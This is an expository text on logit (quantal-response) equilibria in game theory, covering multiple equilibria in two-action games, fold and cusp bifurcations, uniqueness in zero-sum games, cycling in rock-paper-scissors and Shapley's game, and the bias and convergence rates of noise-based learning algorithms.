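When both players have the same temperature, the effect occurs only if the minimum advantage is very small. With Row's payoffs from Up changed to 1 + e and e, and Column's payoffs unchanged, the extra equilibria exist at some common temperature only if e is below about 0.046.

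### Why a standard calculation misses them

When both players have the same temperature, the cautious and middle equilibria form a closed loop as that temperature varies. The loop is separate from the principal branch and reaches neither zero nor infinite temperature, so following the logit equilibria from random play or back from the Nash equilibrium will not lead to it. The logit routine in Gambit computes only the principal branch.

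This could mislead a researcher who estimates a temperature from data. On the principal branch, Column's probability of Left falls from 50% to about 31% as the temperature drops to about 0.6, then rises toward 100% as the temperature drops further. If the players were at the cautious equilibrium, where Column almost never plays Left, no temperature on the principal branch would fit their choices well. The researcher might then reject logit equilibrium even though the players were exactly at one.

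### Which equilibrium learning reaches

Kianercy and Galstyan's stability test for two-action games shows that players can learn two of the three equilibria. At T = 1/8, the product of the gains is about 0.04 at the cautious equilibrium, 4.2 at the middle one and close to zero at the near-Nash one. The middle equilibrium is therefore unstable and the other two are stable.

Under the smooth best-response dynamics, players who start from an even mix reach the near-Nash equilibrium. Column moves toward Right at first, because Left loses 1 on average when Row mixes evenly. When Row's probability of Up reaches 75%, Column is still playing Left about 30% of the time. From then on Left is the better choice, and the probabilities of Up and Left both rise toward 99.97%.

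If Row starts from an even mix and Column's initial probability of Left is below about 22%, play ends at the cautious equilibrium instead, because Row moves toward Up too slowly to persuade Column to take the risk. If Column starts by never playing Left, play reaches the near-Nash equilibrium only if Row's initial probability of Up is above about 73%.

In smooth fictitious play, random early choices also affect which equilibrium the players approach. By the theorem of Benaïm and Hirsch, the record of play has a positive probability of converging to each of the two stable equilibria from any starting point. Play can therefore settle permanently far from the only Nash equilibrium, even though one player has a dominant action.

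Players at the cautious equilibrium can leave it if their common temperature rises above 0.279 or falls below 0.0104 and stays there long enough. They then move to the only remaining equilibrium, and they stay near the Nash equilibrium when the temperature returns to 1/8. In the stag hunt, only raising the temperature could move players out of the hare equilibrium.

Changing one player's temperature can do the opposite. Suppose both players are near the Nash equilibrium at T = 1/8, and Row's temperature slowly rises. Once it passes about 0.61, Row plays Down so often that Column switches to Right. If Row's temperature then slowly falls back to 1/8, the players stay at the cautious equilibrium, where both are worse off than they were near the Nash equilibrium.

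### Unequal temperatures

Kianercy and Galstyan classify all two-action games by the number of logit equilibria they can have when the players' temperatures may differ. Their classification uses each player's indifference point, the probability of the opponent's first action at which the player's two actions have equal expected payoffs. In the game above, Column's indifference point is 0.75, measured as the probability that Row plays Up. Row's is −0.01. Because a probability can't be negative, Row is never indifferent.

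Apart from games whose response curves slope in opposite directions, which always have a single logit equilibrium, there are three cases:

| Players with a dominant action | Nash equilibria | When three logit equilibria are possible |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Three | At low temperatures |
| One | One | If the other player's best response to the dominant action is the worse choice against a random opponent |
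| Both | One | In some games, and only if neither temperature is too low |

The example game falls under the second case. Left is the best response to Up, but it loses 1 on average when Row plays at random.

To see why one player can have an arbitrarily low temperature in this case, suppose Column always plays an exact best response. Always playing Right is a best response if Row then plays Up less than 75% of the time, which requires 0.01/T to be less than ln 3, where T is Row's temperature. Always playing Left is a best response if Row then plays Up more than 75% of the time, which requires 1.01/T to be more than ln 3. Both conditions hold when T is between 0.0091 and 0.92. Kianercy and Galstyan derive the same limits for the general case.

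When Column's temperature is 1/8, the game has three logit equilibria if Row's temperature is between about 0.044 and 0.61. This range narrows as Column's temperature rises. If Row's temperature is fixed at 1/8, there are three equilibria whenever Column's is below about 0.20.

The extra equilibria disappear when both temperatures are low enough. Any that remained as the temperatures fell to zero would have to approach the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is strict, and at low temperatures there is only one logit equilibrium near a strict Nash equilibrium.

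Yang and colleagues' results also explain what happens when Column starts at a very high temperature and slowly cools while Row's temperature stays fixed. A very noisy Column plays Left half the time, so Up's advantage is 0.51. If Row's temperature is below 0.51/ln 3, or about 0.46, Row plays Up more than 75% of the time and Column shifts toward Left as it cools. If Row's temperature is higher, Column shifts toward Right.

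### An error about equal temperatures

Kianercy and Galstyan also claim that when the two temperatures are equal, a game with a single Nash equilibrium has one globally stable rest point at every positive temperature. The game above contradicts this, since it has three logit equilibria when both temperatures are 1/8.

The mistake is in a footnote. At a temperature where two equilibria merge, the product of the gains is 1. Combining this condition with Row's equilibrium equation gives a quadratic in T. For the game above, with u = ln(p/(1 − p)), the quadratic is

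[u² + 1/(4p(1 − p))]T² − 1.02uT + 0.0101 = 0.

The footnote's condition for a positive solution is that the first and last coefficients have opposite signs. That condition guarantees exactly one positive root, and it holds only if the player's indifference point lies between 0 and 1. But a quadratic can also have two positive roots, in which case the first and last coefficients have the same sign and the middle one has the opposite sign, as they do here.

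At p = 0.587, for example, the roots are about 0.03 and 0.279. At p = 0.727, they are about 0.010 and 0.44. Only 0.279 in the first case and 0.010 in the second also satisfy Column's equation. These are the two limits of the temperature range.

A simpler argument, using the same equivalence between payoffs and precision as the tax proposal of Wolpert and colleagues, shows that the claim cannot be right. If a game has extra equilibria when Row's temperature is 0.2 and Column's is 0.02, multiplying Column's payoffs by 10 gives a game with the same equilibria when both temperatures are 0.2. This rescaling does not change the Nash equilibrium or the indifference points. The classification correctly states that extra equilibria are possible at unequal temperatures, so they are also possible at equal temperatures.

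The error does not affect the classification itself, which treats the two temperatures as independent.

### Folds and cusps

Catastrophe theory, which the mathematician René Thom introduced in the 1960s, studies how smooth changes in a system's parameters can make its equilibria appear, disappear or jump. Harré, Harris and McCallum (2019), in *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics*, illustrate it with a system whose equilibria solve

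x³ = u₁x + u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are parameters. The solutions are the points where a cubic curve meets a straight line. If u₁ is zero or negative, they meet once. If u₁ is positive, they meet three times as long as u₂ is close enough to zero, which means 27u₂² < 4u₁³.

The edges of this region are fold bifurcations, as are both ends of the temperature range in the worked game. They meet in a cusp at u₁ = u₂ = 0, where all three equilibria merge. If u₂ stays at zero while u₁ rises through zero, the system goes through a pitchfork bifurcation, as the coin-matching coordination game does at T = 1.

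Four parameters affect the logit equilibria of a two-action game: the two indifference points, and each player's precision multiplied by the slope of that player's payoff advantage. Thom showed that systems with up to four parameters can have seven basic types of catastrophe, some more complicated than a cusp. To prove that only folds and cusps occur in these games, Adam Harris, Scott McCallum and Michael Harré construct a smooth function of the players' strategies whose stationary points are the logit equilibria (*On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*).

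They also found a structure they call a "pleated loop", in which two pitchfork bifurcations face each other, so that one equilibrium splits into three as the temperature falls and the three later merge back into one. This happens in games with a single Nash equilibrium, including some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both cooperated.

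### A Prisoner's Dilemma with equal temperatures

The Prisoner's Dilemma can have several logit equilibria even when both players have the same precision. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0.05 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3.05 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore gains 1.05 by defecting against a cooperator but only 0.05 by defecting against a defector.

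Let x and y be the two players' probabilities of defecting. With a common temperature, the logit equilibria solve

T ln(x/(1 − x)) = 1.05 − y and T ln(y/(1 − y)) = 1.05 − x.

There is always a solution with x = y, and at high temperature it is the only one. As the temperature falls, two more solutions branch off from it at T = 0.144 and merge back into it at T = 0.016. There are therefore three equilibria when the precision λ is between about 7 and 61.

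At T = 0.05, for example, both players defect 92.5% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium, which is unstable. In each of the two stable equilibria, one player defects 99.8% of the time and the other 73.9%. The second player gains only about 0.05 by defecting against someone who almost always defects. Because this gain is roughly equal to the temperature, the second player still cooperates about a quarter of the time, which gives the first player a strong incentive to defect. Two identical players can therefore behave very differently, and the one who cooperates more often earns less.

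Harré, Harris and McCallum (2024), in *Mathematica code for the topological analysis of Thom's Catastrophes*, report that loops of this kind occur when the indifference points lie outside the range from 0 to 1 by less than about 0.1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, both points are at 1.05. For symmetric games with a common temperature, the condition means that the gain from defecting against a defector must be less than about 9% of the gain from defecting against a cooperator.

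Many versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma do not meet this condition. In Kianercy and Galstyan's example, a player who defects instead of cooperating gains 1 if the opponent cooperates and 2 if the opponent defects. Both response curves therefore slope upward, but each player's dominant action is also the best response to the other player's dominant action. The game has only one logit equilibrium at every pair of temperatures.

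The loops in the two games look different because the Prisoner's Dilemma is symmetric and the worked game is not. A small difference between the players can break the pitchfork bifurcations at both ends of a pleated loop. One of the stable equilibria then joins the principal branch, and the other forms a separate closed loop with the unstable one, as in the worked game.

### Why matching pennies has no extra equilibria

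Equilibria can merge or split only where the product of the two gains equals 1, and that product is always negative in a matching-pennies-type game.

Reversing the signs of Column's payoffs in the worked game makes Left worth −1 against Up and 3 against Down. Up is still dominant, but its advantage when Column plays Right is still only 0.01, too small to have much effect on Row's noisy choice. But now, if Row plays Up less often, Column plays Left more often, which makes Up more attractive and leads Row to play it more. At T = 1/8, the only logit equilibrium has Row playing Up about 80% of the time and Column playing Left about 16% of the time.

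## Rock-paper-scissors and larger zero-sum games

In matching pennies, the two players' incentives cancel, so the game has one logit equilibrium at every temperature. The same is true of every two-player zero-sum game, however many actions the players have. The incentives don't cancel in a version of rock-paper-scissors where losing subtracts more from a player's payoff than winning adds, and lowering the temperature can then make the smooth best-response dynamics cycle.

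### One logit equilibrium in every zero-sum game

In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. The winner's payoff is 1, the loser's is −1, and both players get 0 in a tie. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability 1/3. All three actions then have the same expected payoff, so this mix is also a logit equilibrium at every temperature.

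To see that there is no other, take any two-player zero-sum game and let A be the matrix of Row's payoffs. If Column uses the mixed strategy y, Row's action i has an expected payoff of (Ay)ᵢ. Taking logarithms of the logit formula, a logit equilibrium (x, y) satisfies

T ln xᵢ = (Ay)ᵢ + constant.

Suppose that (x′, y′) is another logit equilibrium. Subtract its equation from the first, multiply by xᵢ − x′ᵢ and add up over all of Row's actions. The constants drop out because the differences xᵢ − x′ᵢ add up to zero, which leaves

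T Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(ln xᵢ − ln x′ᵢ) = (x − x′)·A(y − y′).

Column's payoffs are minus Row's, so the same steps for Column give

T Σ (yⱼ − y′ⱼ)(ln yⱼ − ln y′ⱼ) = −(x − x′)·A(y − y′).

When we add the two equations, the right sides cancel, so the terms on the left sum to zero. Each of these terms is positive unless its two probabilities are equal, because a larger number has a larger logarithm. The two equilibria must therefore be the same.

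The left sides can also be written with relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(x‖x′) = Σ xᵢ ln(xᵢ/x′ᵢ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(x‖x′) is zero if x and x′ are the same and positive otherwise. The left side of Row's equation equals T[D(x‖x′) + D(x′‖x)]. The proof also works if each player has a different temperature, since each left side is still zero or positive.

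### Zero-sum networks

*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) extends the result to networks. Each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour and must use the same strategy in all of them. The players' payoffs must sum to zero, possibly after multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive constant, but the individual games need not be zero-sum.

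The proof needs one more step. Let B(x, z) be the total payoff when each player uses their strategy in profile x against neighbours who use theirs in profile z. Because the game is zero-sum, B(x, x) = 0 for every profile x. Applying this to x, x′ and the profile halfway between them gives B(x, x′) + B(x′, x) = 0, so the right sides of all the players' equations still add to zero.

A zero-sum game can have several logit equilibria if its players do not interact in pairs. Take the coordination game in which both players win when their coins match, and make it zero-sum by adding a third player who has only one action and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. The first two players still have three logit equilibria below T = 1. The third player's payoff depends on whether the other two match, so it cannot be written as the sum of payoffs from separate games with each of them.

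A zero-sum network can have infinitely many Nash equilibria but only one logit equilibrium at each temperature. In an example from Leonardos and colleagues, players stand in a line. Each gets 1 for matching the next player and 1 for differing from the previous one, and loses 1 for each failure. The line starts with a dummy player who always shows Heads and ends with one who always shows Tails. With three real players between them, it is a Nash equilibrium for the first and third to show Tails while the second mixes Heads and Tails in any proportion, because whatever the second player wins from one neighbour, it loses to the other. If all three have the same temperature, the second player mixes evenly in the only logit equilibrium. Lowering that temperature therefore selects one of the Nash equilibria.

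### Why learning converges

Hofbauer and Hopkins's convergence proof for matching pennies, which tracks the sum of what the players could gain by switching at once to their smooth responses, covers every two-player zero-sum game. With logit noise, this sum has a simple form. If Row and Column currently use x and y, and their logit responses are X and Y, it is

G = T[D(x‖X) + D(y‖Y)].

Under the smooth best-response dynamics, the players' effects on each other's potential gains cancel, which leaves

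dG/dt = −G − T[D(X‖x) + D(Y‖y)].

So G falls at least as fast as exp(−t) at any temperature and for any number of actions. G is zero only at the logit equilibrium, so play converges to that equilibrium from every starting point. This makes G a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path. Hofbauer and Sandholm use G, with the sign reversed, in their convergence result for smooth fictitious play. The same formula for dG/dt holds in zero-sum networks, with one pair of terms per player.

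For Q-learning, Leonardos and colleagues use the relative entropy between the equilibrium p and the current strategies x. It changes at the rate

−Σ T[D(p‖x) + D(x‖p)],

where the sum is over the players, each with their own temperature. If one player's temperature is zero, that player's term vanishes and the proof no longer guarantees convergence.

They tested this on a line of seven players plus the two dummy players, running each setting 100 times. With no noise, the even-numbered players ended at a different mix in every run. When only the first three players were noisy, players 4 and 6 still ended in different places. When all seven were noisy, every run reached the same equilibrium. In a two-player matching-pennies-type game, by contrast, noise in one player's choices was enough for convergence.

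### When losing costs more than winning pays

Now suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors has payoff 1 and a loss has payoff −L. Pairs of players come from one large population, and x gives the share playing each action.

The even mix is still the only logit equilibrium at every temperature. To see why, suppose that rock is the most common action. If paper is second, rock must pay at least as much as paper, which requires

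(1 + L) × scissors ≥ rock + L × paper,

where each word stands for that action's share. But scissors is the least common action, so this is possible only if all three shares are equal. If scissors is second, comparing scissors with paper leads to the same conclusion. The other cases follow by symmetry.

Near the even mix, the smooth best-response dynamics have the eigenvalues

−1 + (L − 1)/(6T) ± i(L + 1)/(2√3·T).

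If L is at most 1, the real part is negative at every temperature. If L is greater than 1, the even mix becomes unstable when T falls below (L − 1)/6, through a Hopf bifurcation like the one in Jordan's game. The shares of the three actions lie in a plane, so the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem applies. Since the only rest point is now unstable, play from every other starting point approaches a cycle.

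For L = 2, the critical temperature is 1/6. As the temperature approaches zero, the cycle approaches a triangle with three equal stages, in which the population moves toward rock, then paper, then scissors. Each action's share varies between 1/7 and 4/7, and a full cycle takes about 2.1 units of time. Players lose slightly less on this cycle than at the equilibrium, an average of 0.31 per game instead of 0.33, because ties are more common when many players choose the same action.

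If the two roles have separate populations, the even mix is unstable at temperatures below |L − 1|/6, so it also loses stability when L < 1, where a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts. It is stable at every temperature only when L = 1, the zero-sum case. This agrees with Hofbauer and Hopkins's result that a mixed equilibrium is stable under every form of noise only in rescaled zero-sum games.

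*Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* reports that people also cycle in laboratory versions of the game that are not zero-sum and are played in continuous time. One proposed prediction for such games is the average position over the low-temperature cycle, known as the TASP (time average of the Shapley polygon). Biggar and Papadimitriou cite several experimental papers that compare the TASP with the Nash equilibrium. An experiment on the game above could not distinguish the two, because by symmetry both give each action one third.

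### Cycles and folds with three actions

In *Multiple equilibria and limit cycles in evolutionary games with Logit Dynamics*, Hommes and Ochea (2012) compare logit dynamics with the replicator dynamics in two simple three-strategy games. They find that stable cycles can arise through a generic Hopf bifurcation under logit dynamics, but not under the replicator dynamics.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how the replicator and logit dynamics differ. Under the replicator dynamics, play circles the even mix forever if L = 1, converges to it if L is smaller, and spirals out to the edge, where actions die out, if L is larger. No stable cycle forms between the even mix and the edge. Logit noise keeps every action in use, so play that moves away from the even mix has to settle into a cycle before it reaches the edge.

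Their second finding is that logit equilibria can appear and disappear through folds, which the replicator dynamics also rule out. A three-action coordination game shows how. Suppose players from one population get 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise. In any logit equilibrium at least two of the actions have equal shares. If the third has share a, then

T = (3a − 1)/(2 ln(2a/(1 − a)))

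unless all three shares are equal. For a above 1/3, the right side first rises with a, reaching a maximum of 0.364 at a = 0.585, and then falls.

| Temperature | Logit equilibria | Stable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.364 | 1 | The even mix |
| Between 0.333 and 0.364 | 7 | The even mix and three that favour one action |
| Below 0.333 | 7 | Three that favour one action |

At T = 0.35, for example, the population can stay at the even mix or settle with 74% choosing the same action. Such uneven equilibria branch off from the even mix when it loses stability in the two-action game, but with three actions they appear at a higher temperature and some distance from the even mix. If the temperature falls slowly from a high value, the three-action population therefore stays at the even mix until T = 1/3 and then jumps to an uneven equilibrium.

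An earlier working paper, *Multiple steady states, limit cycles and chaotic attractors in evolutionary games* (2010), also reports chaotic behaviour, using games with up to four strategies.

### Shapley's game

Unlike rock-paper-scissors, which is symmetric, Lloyd Shapley's 1964 game gives the two players different goals. It was the first example in which fictitious play fails to converge. In a simple version, Row wins 1 by choosing the same action as Column, and Column wins 1 by choosing the action one step ahead of Row's.

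| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The even mix is the only Nash equilibrium and the only logit equilibrium at any temperature. If Row played action 1 more often than action 2, Column would play action 2 more often than action 3, and so would Row, who wants to match. By the same reasoning, Row would also play action 3 more often than action 1, which is impossible.

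The even mix is unstable below T = 1/6 because two eigenvalues there have real part −1 + 1/(6T). If Row plays 1 and Column replies with 2, Row switches to 2, Column then switches to 3, and play continues through a cycle of six outcomes. In the low-temperature limit, each action's probability swings between 13% and 59%, and a cycle takes 2.3 units of time. In smooth fictitious play, each cycle therefore takes about ten times as many rounds as the one before.

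Exactly one player wins in each of the six outcomes, whereas somebody wins only two thirds of the time at the equilibrium. Low-temperature learners who fail to reach the equilibrium therefore earn an average of 1/2 per round instead of 1/3.

Biggar and Papadimitriou explain that, with suitable payoffs in place of the ties, this game is the smallest two-player game whose arrows, drawn as for Jordan's game, lead into an inescapable loop of more than four outcomes. Each player needs at least three actions, since fictitious play converges in every game where one player has only two. They also prove that a repeating sequence of outcomes is stable under exact best response if and only if it is stable under the replicator dynamics, and give an efficient test of whether a given sequence is stable. Fictitious play can also be chaotic, as in a numerical example cited in *Fictitious Play in 3×3 Games*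 (2007).

### A test for which mixed equilibria can be learned

In So and Ma's theory, these games differ from zero-sum games in whether both players could gain by leaving the equilibrium together. For each player, they take the payoff at a new profile and subtract what the player would get by keeping the equilibrium strategy while the others moved. This removes the part of the payoff that the player cannot influence. The equilibrium is strategically Pareto optimal if no joint deviation makes this difference positive for everyone.

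In a two-player zero-sum game where both players mix over all their actions, the two differences add up to zero, so they cannot both be positive. Both can be positive in Shapley's game. For example, if Row always plays 1 and Column splits evenly between 1 and 2, each wins half the time, while keeping the even mix over all three actions would give either player only a third.

So and Ma call a mixed equilibrium uniformly stable if play rotates around it whatever the shape of the noise. All such equilibria pass the test against nearby deviations, and So and Ma's gradual learners can reach them. But if uniform stability fails at the equilibrium itself, some smooth learning rule cannot get closer to it than a certain distance, however small its steps.

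The result does not extend to pure equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, players readily learn to defect, although both would do better if both cooperated. Players who learn a mixed equilibrium in So and Ma's sense avoid this kind of collective mistake, even though each considers only their own payoff.

### How far a logit equilibrium is from Nash

Because learning converges reliably in zero-sum games with noise, algorithms that compute Nash equilibria often add noise. The noise biases the result, since the logit equilibrium usually differs from the Nash equilibrium.

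There is a simple bound on how much any player could gain by deviating. Suppose a player has n actions with expected payoffs u, and let y be the logit response. It maximises y·u + T·H(y), so for any other strategy z,

z·u − y·u ≤ T[H(y) − H(z)] ≤ T ln n.

The last step holds because entropy lies between 0 and ln n. At a logit equilibrium, no player can therefore gain more than T times the logarithm of their number of actions by deviating. In *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex*, Tatarenko and Etesami (2025) use this bound to choose the temperature. Setting T to ε/ln n, where n is the largest number of actions any player has, keeps the error at or below ε.

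The bound is somewhat loose. With two actions, the most a player can lose by using the logit response is 0.28T, while the bound is 0.69T. With 1,000 actions, the figures are 4.4T and 6.9T. The loss is largest when one action is best and all the others are equally bad, with a gap large enough to lower the player's payoff but too small for the player to avoid them.

The bias appears in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors when a win by rock over scissors counts double, for both the winner's gain and the loser's loss. The Nash equilibrium is then 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors.

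| Temperature | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain from always playing paper | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 39% | 24% | 0.13 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 23% | 0.034 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.0035 | 0.011 |

At low temperatures, the possible gain is about 0.35T, roughly a third of the bound.

### Cooling and resetting

One way to remove the bias is to lower the temperature during learning. Leonardos and colleagues suggest lowering it slowly while strategies adjust quickly, so that play stays close to the current logit equilibrium. They tested two schedules in a matching-pennies-type game whose Nash mixes are one third and two thirds. One schedule lowered the temperature steadily from a high start, and the other raised it from a low start before lowering it. Play reached the Nash equilibrium under both schedules, but circled it when there was no noise.

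A lower temperature also makes simple learning rules slower in discrete rounds. A second method keeps the temperature fixed and changes the strategy that the noise pulls players toward. It replaces the even mix of ordinary logit choice with a reference strategy r, so that a player chooses action i with probability proportional to rᵢ·exp(uᵢ/T). The algorithm finds the equilibrium for the current r, makes it the new r and repeats.

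If a reset changes nothing, every action in use must have the same payoff, so players who use all their actions are at a Nash equilibrium. The subtraction from the uniqueness proof also shows that in a two-player zero-sum game, each reset reduces the total relative entropy between any Nash equilibrium and the players' strategies.

In the rock-paper-scissors game with a doubled stake, the first equilibrium at T = 0.1 is off by about two percentage points. Each reset divides the error by about seven, so two resets bring it below 0.1 percentage points without lowering the temperature. At T = 1, a reset removes only about a fifth of the error. A higher temperature makes each equilibrium easier to find but requires more resets.

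### How many rounds are needed

Recent papers show how quickly players can reach an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than ε by deviating. So and Ma's gradual learners need on the order of 1/ε² rounds because they must take very small steps at low temperature.

Better updates reduce this to roughly 1/ε. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* studies zero-sum networks in which play passes through H stages and the players' actions can affect which situation comes next. Its algorithm is optimistic, meaning each player first updates using the latest payoff estimate as a prediction, then corrects the update once the others have moved. The prediction offsets most of the overshooting, so players can take larger steps at low temperature.

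With N players and A actions each, the algorithm needs on the order of N²H³ log A/ε rounds, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. The guarantee applies to the strategies in the final round as well as to their average over all rounds. In the experiments, the algorithm reached the target accuracy, and the number of rounds grew in line with 1/ε as the temperature fell.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that every player knows all the rules and payoffs and sees everyone's current mixed strategy. The game must also have a fixed end, because finding stationary equilibria in games that continue indefinitely is computationally hard in general.

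For two-player zero-sum games with n actions, Dziwoki and Horčík (2026) prove in *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games* that fictitious play with Gumbel shocks finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in an expected number of rounds of order log n/ε². Without shocks, fictitious play needs at least n rounds in some games. No algorithm that relies only on exact best responses can guarantee fewer than √n rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

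The temperature in their algorithm also falls as it runs, although the size of the shocks never changes. They add the shocks to each action's total payoff against the opponent's past play rather than to its average payoff. After k rounds, this has the same effect as adding shocks k times smaller to the average, so the temperature falls in proportion to 1/k. With 1,000 actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the temperature is about 0.08 after 100 rounds and 0.002 at the end of a run of about 3,300 rounds. Each run succeeds with probability at least one half, so the algorithm needs at most two runs on average.

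They also add random shocks to Double Oracle, an algorithm that solves a small version of the game, adds each player's best response to it and repeats. In one test game, both players pick a number from 1 to n and the higher number wins. If Double Oracle always breaks ties between best responses by picking the lowest winning number, it raises the numbers one at a time and needs n steps. With random shocks, it is equally likely to pick any winning number, which on average halves the distance to the top. For n = 1,000, it then needs at most about 29 steps on average.

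Shocks also reduced the number of steps in a path-planning game, where one player looks for the lowest-cost route across a grid and the other raises the cost of one link, but they made no difference in games with random payoffs. Adding a separate shock to every action takes a long time when there are many actions, unless the game's structure lets the algorithm perturb a few underlying rewards instead.

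*Thermal Min-Max Games* (Ichikawa, 2026) studies random games and gives each player a separate temperature. The model draws whole mixed strategies at random, with better ones more likely, and includes logit equilibrium as a special case. Its formulas for very large games rely on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but they closely match calculations for games of moderate size. At zero temperature, the formulas imply that when both players have the same number of actions, each typically uses only half of them. A logit equilibrium also gives positive probability to the other half, which is one source of its bias.

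Outside zero-sum games, the bias bound still holds, but finding a logit equilibrium at low temperature can be hard because it would give an approximate Nash equilibrium, and computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can find one in every two-player game. Tatarenko and Etesami therefore offer only heuristics for the general case. These heuristics use the fact that logit equilibria give every action positive probability, which turns the search into a set of equations to solve. Adding noise does not remove the difficulty, because an accurate answer may require a temperature far below the level at which learning reliably converges.
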